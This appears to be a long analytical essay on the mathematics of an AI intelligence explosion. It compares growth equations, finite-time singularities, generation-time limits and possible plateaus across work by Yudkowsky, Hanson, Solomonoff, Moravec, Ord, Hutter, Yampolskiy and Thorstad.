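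Yudkowsky now had a better reason to expect software to come first. He pointed out that an investment that returns 100 times its cost in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001 times its cost in an hour, if the returns can be reinvested, because the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI should therefore improve its code before it builds factories. The calculation assumes that the AI keeps finding hourly gains of the same size, and Yudkowsky accepted that changes to the code would eventually hit a ceiling.

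Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. He argued that the fossil record doesn't suggest that natural selection needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. If a constant outside pressure could produce steady gains, an AI that applied its own growing intelligence to the problem should produce accelerating ones. This evidence counts against the idea that better minds quickly become too hard to design, at least up to the human level. It is weaker evidence about how hard the same steps are for an AI, and Yudkowsky thought the difficulty curves for evolution and for engineers were "almost certainly different".

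He also softened the claim that an AI must surge or stall. He now allowed for a border region between "bottleneck" and "breakthrough", in which an AI makes slow, steady progress by itself. He thought this region "need not be wide", and that any AI in it would be moving towards faster growth.

### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The "crossover" is the point beyond which most of the effort comes from the AI.

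The crossover concerns who does most of the improving, so an AI can pass it without reaching the Transcend Point. Suppose engineers add 10 points to an AI in every round, and the AI has a loop gain of 0.8. The gains settle at 50 points a round, of which the AI contributes 40, or 80%, putting it well past the crossover. If the engineers then leave, the next gains are 40, 32 and 25.6 points, and they keep shrinking toward zero, adding 200 points in all. In this simple case, the AI's share of the work settles at its loop gain, so the crossover comes at a loop gain of 0.5 and the Transcend Point at 1.

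In 2002, Yudkowsky used separate series of stages for the AI's share of the work and for whether its improvements led to new ones. Later terms are often less precise. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined an intelligence explosion by its result, as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Ord, who credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Yudkowsky, uses it for everything from research in which people do almost all the work to research in which AI does most of it. A laboratory could therefore report recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense long before the crossover, and with a loop gain close to zero.

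## Would the reaction run forever or reach infinity in a finite time?

Yudkowsky left open whether an AI's self-improvement, once it sustained itself, would continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time or die out far above human intelligence. He wrote only that it depended on "who you ask".

An AI's ability can grow forever without ever reaching infinity. If it doubles every year, for example, it is still finite on any given date. In a finite-time singularity, by contrast, the AI passes every finite level of ability before a fixed date. Mathematics can determine which of these happens for any particular growth equation.

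### Recursive Moore's law

Two years earlier, in November 1996, Yudkowsky had told Hanson on the Extropians list that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that this depends on how quickly inventing smarter beings gets harder. Each step might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings take longer over it, and he thought people knew far too little to rule that out.

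Yudkowsky answered with a version of the Moore's law argument that he later disowned. Under Moore's law, computing power doubles about every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs, he reasoned, each doubling should take two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the programs experience them. Each doubling also makes the programs think twice as fast, so the total in calendar years is:

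2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Computing power therefore reaches infinity four years after the programs match human researchers. Yudkowsky claimed that progress could outpace any growth in a task's difficulty without extra intelligence, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

The next day, Hanson told Yudkowsky that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Hanson was right to pick out that assumption, because it implies that doubling a computer's speed never gets any harder. To include his original objection in the calculation, suppose each doubling takes w times as much work as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast, so each doubling takes w/2 times as long as the previous one.

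In Yudkowsky's version, w is 1. If w is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the reaction reaches infinity after 8 years. If w is 1.9, it takes 40 years. If w is 2, every doubling takes 2 years and the reaction never reaches infinity. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, as Hanson had suggested might happen with intelligence.

Yudkowsky presumably meant that infinitely fast computers could overcome any difficulty in becoming smarter. Even if that is true, Hanson's question then applies to making computers faster rather than making minds smarter, and there the historical record supports Hanson. In 1998, he wrote that doubling times over the previous half-century had not kept pace with the number of people working on hardware, though he also asked whether anyone had figures. Ord also notes that Moore's law has required more and more labor and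 capital.

By then, Yudkowsky said the argument illustrated positive feedback but wasn't a plausible scenario, because nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He still called it a "least-case argument", since it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. But it also ignored that each doubling would get harder, so it wasn't a true minimum.

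### Solomonoff's infinity point

The idea was older than the mailing list. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had spent much of his career on how machines could learn from data, asked what would happen once machines as capable as human computer scientists became cheap enough to buy in large numbers. He assumed that computing costs halved every four years and expected the halving time to shrink as machines joined the research.

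Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power a dollar buys, starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on new machines. His equations are:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that spending adds researchers, and adds more of them when computing is cheap. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which gives one halving of costs every four years if c stays at 1. Together they give:

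dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² appears because researchers make computing cheaper, and the same money then buys more researchers. For any positive R, c reaches infinity in a finite time. In Solomonoff's main example, 10,000 machines, each as capable as a person, cost $100 million, and people spend $10 million a year on them, so R is 0.1. He put the "infinity point" about 11 years away.

Very little of this growth comes early. According to the equation, the research community takes about 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size. It reaches 100 times that size only six weeks before the infinity point. The timing changes less than proportionally with spending. Spending ten times as much brings the infinity point forward to about four and a half years, and spending a tenth as much delays it to about 21 years.

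Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity. He warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations no longer hold, and that here the doubtful assumption was that costs would keep falling. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and only faith based on past performance suggested that more would follow. He still thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. Ord takes a similar view of all such models. He isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in a real infinity, and he thinks a model is useful if it fits a large part of the growth before breaking down.

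### Which growth equations reach infinity?

In Yudkowsky's version, the programs work at their old speed until a doubling is complete. If each small gain in speed helped immediately, infinity would come sooner. Let s be the programs' speed, starting at 1. A speed that doubles every two subjective years grows at a rate of (ln 2)/2, or about 35%, per subjective year. But each calendar year contains s subjective years, so the growth rate per calendar year is s times as high:

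ds/dt = (ln 2 / 2)s²

The solution is s = 1/(1 − (ln 2 / 2)t), which reaches infinity after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9. The first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of 2, and each later doubling still takes half as long as the one before.

This is one case of a standard family of equations, in which A is capability and k is a constant:

dA/dt = kA^p

After each doubling, the next requires twice as large a gain, but the AI improves 2^p times as fast, where p is the growth exponent. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. The table assumes that k is 1 and A starts at 1.

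| p | Type of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last | When A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 times | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 times | never |
| 1 | exponential | the same | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 times | time 10 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.5 times | time 1 |

The doubling times have a finite total if p is above 1, because each is shorter than the last by a constant factor. If p is 1 or less, they stay the same or get longer, so the total has no limit. Hanson's objection is therefore about the value of p, which falls from 2 to about 1.4 if each doubling of speed takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and to 1 if it takes twice as much.

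The exact date depends on the constants. For growth at least as fast as aI^p, where I is capability, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the latest possible time of infinity for p above 1:

T ≤ I(0)^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1))

With a = (ln 2)/2, p = 2 and a starting value of 1, the right-hand side is 2/ln 2, which matches the result above for recursive Moore's law. If p is barely above 1, the quantity takes very long to reach infinity. With p = 1.001, and a and the starting value both 1, it does so at time 1,000.

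There is no reason why real growth should follow a power of A, so we need a test for any function f in the equation dA/dt = f(A). An AI that improves at the rate f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A) to make a small gain dA. The time to make all the gains, from the starting level A₀ to infinity, is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges to a finite number, A reaches infinity at that time, and if it grows without limit, A never reaches infinity. The test assumes that f stays above zero, because an AI stops improving when its rate of improvement falls to zero.

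Answering Hanson's 1998 question, whether the AI's rate of improvement is a convex function of its intelligence, doesn't settle whether the integral converges. Measurements over a limited range can't settle it either, because the integral covers every level of intelligence up to infinity. Suppose an AI's intelligence, A, starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A² until it reaches 1,000, then follows dA/dt = 1,000A. Every measurement up to time 0.999 fits a curve that reaches infinity at time 1. After that, A doubles about every 0.0007 units of time, but this growth is exponential, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

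### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law family, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. That isn't true in general. The simplest exception is:

dA/dt = A log A

Here log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate, log A, rises with A, so the growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises so slowly that the integral of 1/(A log A) grows without bound. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, an exponential inside an exponential. The table compares this solution with the case where p is 1.1, with both AIs starting at 2.

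| Time | dA/dt = A log A | dA/dt = A^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 168 | 22 |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 97 |
| 4 | 27 quadrillion | 540 |
| 5 | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 4,313 |
| 9.33 | finite | infinite |

The A log A version, which never reaches infinity, is far ahead for almost the whole period. The other AI overtakes it only an extremely short time before time 9.33, when its ability is already a number with more than 3,000 digits. If a practical limit stopped both AIs at a trillion, the A log A version would get there first. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is at any level we might care about.

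Ord argues that a growth rate of A log A could arise naturally if A and log A have different causes. If A is the number of AI researchers, for example, each researcher might become slightly more productive as the others share their results, in proportion to log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested this form for the same reason in 2003, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow. Raising A to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time, while growth could easily fall below the range if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work.

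### The equations of 1998 and 1999

The solution to Yudkowsky's equation of September 1998, t' = e^t, also reaches infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/e^t converges. The equation is more closely related to recursive Moore's law than he seems to have intended. If t is the logarithm of a computer's speed V, then V = e^t and the equation becomes V' = V², which is the continuous version of recursive Moore's law with a different constant. Hanson told Yudkowsky that evening that the new argument seemed "awfully close" to the old one about doubling times, though he didn't spell out how close it was.

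Five months later, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, independently arrived at the same equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He let W be the world's knowledge and assumed that each addition to it multiplies computer speed V by a constant factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W, and both W and V reach infinity in finite time. Moravec thought the most realistic case was people and computers working together, which gives dW/dt = 1 + V. The curve then looks like Moore's law for a long time, until the computers' contribution dominates.

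Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. He then tried weaker assumptions. With V = W, growth was only exponential. To his surprise, W still reached infinity in a finite time with V = W². The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57.

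In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found the boundary between the two. If dx/dt equals x raised to any power above 1, x reaches infinity in a finite time. When the exponent is (n + 1)/n, this happens at t = n, so the date gets later as the exponent approaches 1 but remains finite. Moravec also found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) produces a double exponential that never reaches infinity, but that squaring the factor in brackets makes x reach infinity in a finite time.

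Moravec's equations show how little feedback growth needs to reach infinity in a finite time if it is continuous and unobstructed, but they don't show that real research behaves this way. In 1999, Hal Finney, who had recently posted similar mathematics to the Extropians list, objected that knowledge probably couldn't keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another member replied that the exercise amounted to reinventing fifty years of economic research on growth.

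In the September 1998 exchange, Hanson told Yudkowsky that explosive equations exist but that systems which follow them are very rare in practice. Human population may be an exception. Ord describes a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to a p of 2. This hyperbolic pattern held for a very long time but broke down in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed.

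### When each round takes time

All these equations assume that each gain takes effect immediately. A real AI has to finish writing new code, training a new model or making a new chip before it can use the result. Yudkowsky partly recognized this in 1998, when he replaced Hanson's smooth growth with a sum of gains because "the AI does operate in finite steps".

Whether an AI improves continuously or in steps makes a large difference. An AI that starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at time 1. If it instead adds A² only at the end of each round, and each round takes one unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After ten rounds, its ability is a number with 209 digits, but it is still finite and remains so after every later round.

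Ord proved in August 2026 exactly what such a process needs in order to reach infinity. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and ΔAₙ the gain in that round. A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the requirement on gains the boundlessness condition.

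If the generation times have no finite total, the AI can complete only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. A can therefore reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. These two conditions are also sufficient. Because the total gain grows without limit, a finite number of rounds will take the AI past any given level. Those rounds all finish before the total of all the generation times has elapsed, so the AI passes every level before then.

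Bigger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times have no finite total, so even if an AI multiplies its ability by 2^A in every generation, its ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Now suppose generation n takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to the AI's ability. These times add up to about 100.6 and the total gain has no limit, so the AI's ability reaches infinity in a finite time.

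The theorem also implies that passing the Transcend Point is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching infinity in a finite time. An AI that makes the harmonic gains described earlier never meets Yudkowsky's strict condition, but it would reach infinity within two years if its rounds took a year, six months, three months and so on. An AI with a loop gain of 1,000 in every round would never reach infinity in a finite time if every round took at least a second.

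### A limit on how short a round can get

Recursive Moore's law satisfies both of Ord's conditions, since its generation times add up to four years and its gains in speed have no limit. But its generations would have to become absurdly short, leaving one minute to design, manufacture and install the new chips for the 21st doubling.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting at 24 months, but never less than one month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months the computers are 32 times as fast. The next doubling would have taken 0.75 months, but the minimum makes it and every later doubling take one month. Speed would have reached infinity at 48 months without the minimum, but instead it is 64 times the original at that point and then grows by a factor of 4,096 every year.

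Up to 46.5 months, nobody could tell the two cases apart by measuring speed. The ordinary exponential growth that follows in the second case is little comfort, because after ten years the computers would be about 3 × 10²³ times as fast. Ord makes the same point about much smaller accelerations. If AI made research only ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

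Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Training a better model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that directs the model's work, in seconds. But a better scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects repeated rewriting to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

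It is still hard to decide what counts as a round in this reasoning, because a real AI would improve through several overlapping loops. But the theorem rules out infinity if each gain needs some minimum time to lead to another, even a nanosecond. The practical effect depends on how short that minimum is. If it were one hour in the example above, the computers would reach 32,768 times their original speed about an hour before the 48-month mark, then double in speed every hour.

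Ord's result therefore changes what kind of growth we should expect more than how much we should worry about its speed. Growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time in models with a power of A, but usually doesn't once rounds take time. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% in the first month, and the monthly growth rate rises by 10 percentage points each month. The AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year, and its growth rate would keep rising, but it would never reach infinity in a finite time. Ord sketches a more likely course, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a much faster exponential when rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

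### What would become infinite?

In recursive Moore's law, A measures computing speed, so Hanson's first reply, that computer power isn't smartness, still applies even if A becomes infinite. At infinite speed, Vinge's very fast dog would have all its thoughts at once, but it still couldn't think anything beyond a dog's abilities.

Some changes of scale don't affect whether a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. Chess players' Elo ratings, for example, are essentially logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in that measure, so people can disagree about whether chess programs are improving linearly or exponentially while agreeing about the result of every game. But if either number reached infinity on a certain date, the other would too. A finite-time singularity therefore depends less on the choice of scale than Yudkowsky's strict condition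 for the Transcend Point does.

Other pairs of measures don't go to infinity together. Imagine an AI that fails at 10% of its tasks, and whose failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. It starts with an average of one failure in 10 tasks. After five months this is one in 20, after nine months one in 100, and after ten months it never fails. If M is the average number of tasks per failure, then:

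M = 100/(10 − t)

dM/dt = M²/100

So M follows the same kind of equation as recursive Moore's law and reaches infinity at ten months, although the AI has only gone from 90% to 100% reliability on one set of tasks. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, in which the equations became infinite at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that their choice of coordinates caused this, not the black hole itself.

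Computational efficiency can also mislead in another way. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but Ord doubts it would be enough for tasks where a program cannot reliably judge its own answers. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. If Ord is right, efficiency could become infinite while the AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

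Ord has the same concern about the time horizons published by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. Horizons have been growing exponentially or faster, but METR's longest tasks take people only 16 hours, so its test can't measure anything close to an infinite horizon. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

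## What could make the reaction level off, and how far above human intelligence?

Yudkowsky's third outcome, in which the reaction dies out, is the only one possible for an AI on a fixed set of computers. A finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. On any measure that gives each program a finite score, one of them scores highest, and the AI can't exceed that score by rewriting its code. Adding computers raises this maximum, but only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach. Unless known physics is badly wrong, the reaction can't reach infinity, and eventually it can continue only as fast as the AI can spread through space.

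This leaves open how high the plateau would be. Yudkowsky required it to be unimaginably far above human intelligence, so an AI that leveled off at twice human ability would have passed only an Inflexion Point.

### The positions of 1998

*Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen "Zone Barriers", or ways that humans and superintelligences might end up sharing a world. Most come from science fiction, but two concern the plateau. Yudkowsky rated bottlenecks "slightly plausible" and a basic upper limit on intelligence "not plausible".

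He expected few bottlenecks near the human level, and thought nanotechnology and quantum computing lay not far beyond it. If he was wrong, the world would fill with "Mildly Transhuman beings" that had huge, very fast minds but were roughly as smart as humans, an outcome he called "improbability verging on blasphemy".

He had less to say against an upper limit. He had thought of dozens of uses for a lot of computing power, and he saw no arguments for sharp limits. Neither point is strong, because an AI might have plenty of uses for more computing power without becoming much more intelligent, and in 1998 hardly anyone had looked for arguments on either side.

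Yudkowsky gave a better argument in reply to Damien Sullivan, another participant, who held that people could understand any computable process, if necessary by simulating it with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky answered that someone can follow every step without understanding the whole. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses can't represent the overall behavior of a process that needs 10¹⁸ states. This is a reason to doubt a ceiling exactly at the human level, because a larger mind could represent more. It doesn't show how useful the extra understanding would be.

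Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, took the opposite view. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the process. Michael Nielsen, another physicist on the list, replied that a superintelligence might get around such interruptions, or that they might only be temporary.

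Who is right depends on how quickly the resistance grows. Take the earlier case of dA/dt = A², where an AI that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1, and suppose breakdowns cost the AI an amount proportional to its ability:

dA/dt = A² − 0.5A

The AI's intelligence still reaches infinity, at about time 1.39. If it starts below 0.5, it declines. This resistive term therefore creates a threshold but no ceiling. Growth stops only if the resistance eventually catches up with it, which might happen if failures multiply as more parts of the AI have to work together.

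### A plateau that looks like an explosion

A resistive term that does catch up can stay almost invisible for most of the rise:

dA/dt = A² − A³/1,000

This is one case of a general form Ord uses, in which a damping term starts small and later dominates. The best-known example is logistic growth, which has A and A² instead of A² and A³. Here the AI levels off at 1,000.

| Level | Time reached with no ceiling | Time reached with a ceiling of 1,000 |
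|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 1.005 |
| 900 | 0.999 | 1.008 |
| 990 | 0.999 | 1.010 |
| 1,100 | 0.999 | never |

With a ceiling of 1,000, growth keeps speeding up until the AI reaches level 667, two-thirds of the ceiling. At level A, the damping slows growth by a fraction A/1,000, which is 1% at level 10 and 5% at level 50. During the first fiftyfold increase, someone who could measure the growth rate only to within 5% couldn't tell whether the ceiling was at 1,000 or at a million.

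So to work out how high the plateau is, we need to know what causes the damping. We can't infer the height from how well an explosive model fits the earlier growth.

### How far away are the physical limits?

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which Jafari and colleagues use as one of their limits on self-improvement:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

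The brain runs on about 20 watts. Yudkowsky's 1998 figures, 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons that fire up to 200 times a second, imply at most 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. At that rate, each signal uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 340,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Most neurons fire far less often, so the actual energy per signal is higher. But a signal presumably does more than erase one bit. If it does the work of a thousand erasures, the brain uses only about 340 times the minimum energy.

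Computer chips have more room to improve in energy efficiency. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second on 700 watts. Each calculation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 700 times the estimate above for a signal in the brain, although the two aren't equivalent.

An AI could also use far more power than the human brain's 20 watts. A gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains, and the sun gives off enough for about 2 × 10²⁵. Expansion beyond the sun is slow. Ord points out that our galaxy has some 200 billion stars, but the region an AI could occupy would grow only with the cube of time.

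These limits set a very high ceiling on computation. Jafari and colleagues show that limits on power or bandwidth can rule out infinite capability in a finite time, but this doesn't mean that improvement will level off. An AI that can improve by at most 10 points a year could still improve forever if nothing else stops it.

### Lower ceilings

Ord lists several ceilings that an AI might hit long before it reaches the physical limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best program for the same computer. Such a ceiling lasts until the AI invents a different kind of chip or program, so the height of the plateau depends on whether an AI stuck there is intelligent enough to do that. This is the same architectural bottleneck that Yudkowsky describes.

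A shortage of data would make an AI level off at different points in different subjects. It can generate endless mathematics problems for itself, but much of what a good nurse or diplomat knows was never written down. The AI might end up far above people in some subjects and below them in others.

The starting AI may also have faults that its successors inherit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, worries that bugs that do no visible harm could accumulate from version to version until the AI misjudges its own successors. He also notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. For reasons like these, two seed AIs with the same hardware could stop improving at quite different levels of intelligence.

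Like the minimum generation time, the need for experiments limits how fast the AI improves more than how intelligent it eventually becomes. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking makes it only ten times faster. The need for experiments lowers the level at which improvement stops only where the AI can't get the information at all, for instance because it would need a particle accelerator too large to build.

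Some problems remain hard for any intelligence. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that can handle 50 parts will handle only 70 after becoming a million times faster. A cleverer method can still find a better approximate answer on the same machine, so Yampolskiy overstates the point when he writes that improvements on such problems will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. But there may be little left to gain. If a delivery company's routes are already within 2% of the shortest possible, a superintelligent route planner can save at most 2% of the distance.

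An AI whose self-improvement has leveled off could be vastly better than people at some tasks and barely better at others, because tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Researchers solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw, so no intelligence can beat a perfect player. In chess, the best programs are far better than the best humans. In weather forecasting, if errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days.

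### Hutter's two explosions

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence, distinguished two kinds of explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A speed explosion makes the same minds run faster and faster, while an intelligence explosion makes minds better at solving problems.

Hutter considered a speed explosion in a society of minds living inside computers. If their whole simulated world sped up together, they would notice no change except that the world outside had slowed down. At a million times human speed, they would live through a year in about 31 seconds of our time, but they might still be no smarter than we are. The limits on energy and matter apply directly to the speed explosion, but they don't determine how intelligent a mind can become with a given amount of computation.

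Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper bound. It does on the measure that he had developed earlier with Shane Legg:

intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments get more weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI, an ideal agent that would need infinite computing power, gets the highest score.

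A bound like this isn't very informative, because any test with a maximum score has one. Jafari and colleagues' scale also has a maximum, although their paper is about when capability becomes infinite. They measure capability on a logarithmic scale, by how close an AI's errors are to the lowest achievable level. An AI that starts with three times the minimum error can gain at most ln 3, or about 1.1, as long as the error really can't go below that minimum. Neither formula can be used to work out what an AI near the top of the scale could do that people can't, which would be more useful to know.

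### Proofs that self-improvement can't go far

Yampolskiy collects arguments against self-improvement, some much better than others. He offers one as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it rewrote itself into a program that could, the rewriting would count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. The same reasoning would prove that nobody who can't do calculus can learn it. The mistake is confusing what a program can do now with what it can do eventually.

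He also reports Matt Mahoney's result that the information in the nth version of a self-improving program can grow only with the logarithm of n. Anyone who has the first version can recreate the nth by running the process n times, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. After a million rounds, the program can have gained only about 20 bits.

Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a program can gain very little knowledge in practice. But the result applies only to programs that receive nothing from outside, and information in this sense isn't the same as ability. A chess program that starts with just the rules and plays against itself gains almost no information by Mahoney's standard, yet it can become better than any human.

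Yampolskiy's own proposal is RSI (recursive self-improvement) Convergence Theory. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different seed AIs will all reach it, then shrink their code to run faster, and so arrive at the same smallest program. That program would be a practical approximation of AIXI. He lists exceptions, such as when several programs tie for shortest. The larger problem is that the theory assumes the AIs reach the limit, and AIs that stall below it may have little in common.

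### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the fullest case that growth would level off too early. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and that the idea of general intelligence makes sense, but he objects to the claim that AIs would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend that claim, set a minimum of two or three orders of magnitude, while Chalmers required a gap like the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Growth would have to stay rapid until AI had crossed that whole gap, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

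He argues that ideas usually get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 from 1971 to 2014, so Moore's law continued over that period only because the industry spent far more on research.

Ord partly answers this by noting that in the standard growth models, diminishing returns alone never stop growth. If dA/dt = √A, for example, A still eventually passes every limit. Thorstad's evidence about ideas therefore counts more against a fast rise than against a high plateau. Ord adds that unending growth is only a feature of these simple equations, and that other equations with diminishing returns do level off.

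Thorstad's other main example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion, and calls the overall effect relatively modest.

The effect is modest only if we start in 1900, when the population was already about a seventh of its expected maximum of 11 billion. The hyperbolic growth that Kremer found began a million years ago with about 125,000 people, and growing from that to 11 billion is an 88,000-fold increase. The example is good evidence that explosive growth ends, but it gives no reason to expect it to end soon.

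Some defenders of an intelligence explosion make a weaker claim. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay by Loosemore and Goertzel, notes that Good was more concerned with the beginning of the explosion than with its end or extent. On that view, an AI that went quickly from human level to significantly above it would be enough. In the Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that people retreat to weaker versions like this when challenged. The weaker version is reasonable in itself, but the complaint is fair against anyone who defends it and then draws conclusions that need the stronger one.

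### Does a distant limit mean a distant plateau?

Yampolskiy concludes that we are probably very far from the ultimate limits, so there is "plenty of room for improvement at the top". He says an AI that achieved such a large improvement would seem superintelligent to us even if its progress eventually stopped. A typical self-improving AI might not get that far, because it would stop at the first limit it couldn't get past.

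One of his own examples, a compiler that optimizes its own code, shows how early the reaction can level off. The compiler might become 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second, and then hardly improve. It would level off about 24% above its starting speed whether the physical limit was a hundred or a trillion times higher.

This distance is also measured in computation, and the gain in intelligence it allows depends on how intelligence grows with computation. A computer that closed the brain's 340,000-fold gap in energy efficiency and ran on a gigawatt of power would do about 1.7 × 10¹³ times the brain's computation. Intelligence would increase about 4 million times if it grew with the square root of computation, but only about 21 times if it grew with the tenth root. Thorstad raises a similar doubt about past growth. Doubling every two years gives a 33-million-fold increase over fifty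 years, and he asks what "intelligence" could mean if AI had become that much more intelligent.

Supporting the inference would require evidence about how intelligence grows with computation, and about whether an AI's gains would stay large enough to carry it through the whole range. Measurements near the human level cover only the beginning of that range. Better evidence would come from an open-ended field, such as algorithm design, in which AIs had already gone far beyond people and were still making gains as large as before. The level an AI could reach also depends on whether it could make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, such as better algorithms when it lacks chips (a question that already arises in AI research). If it can't, its intelligence would level off at the first limit it reaches.

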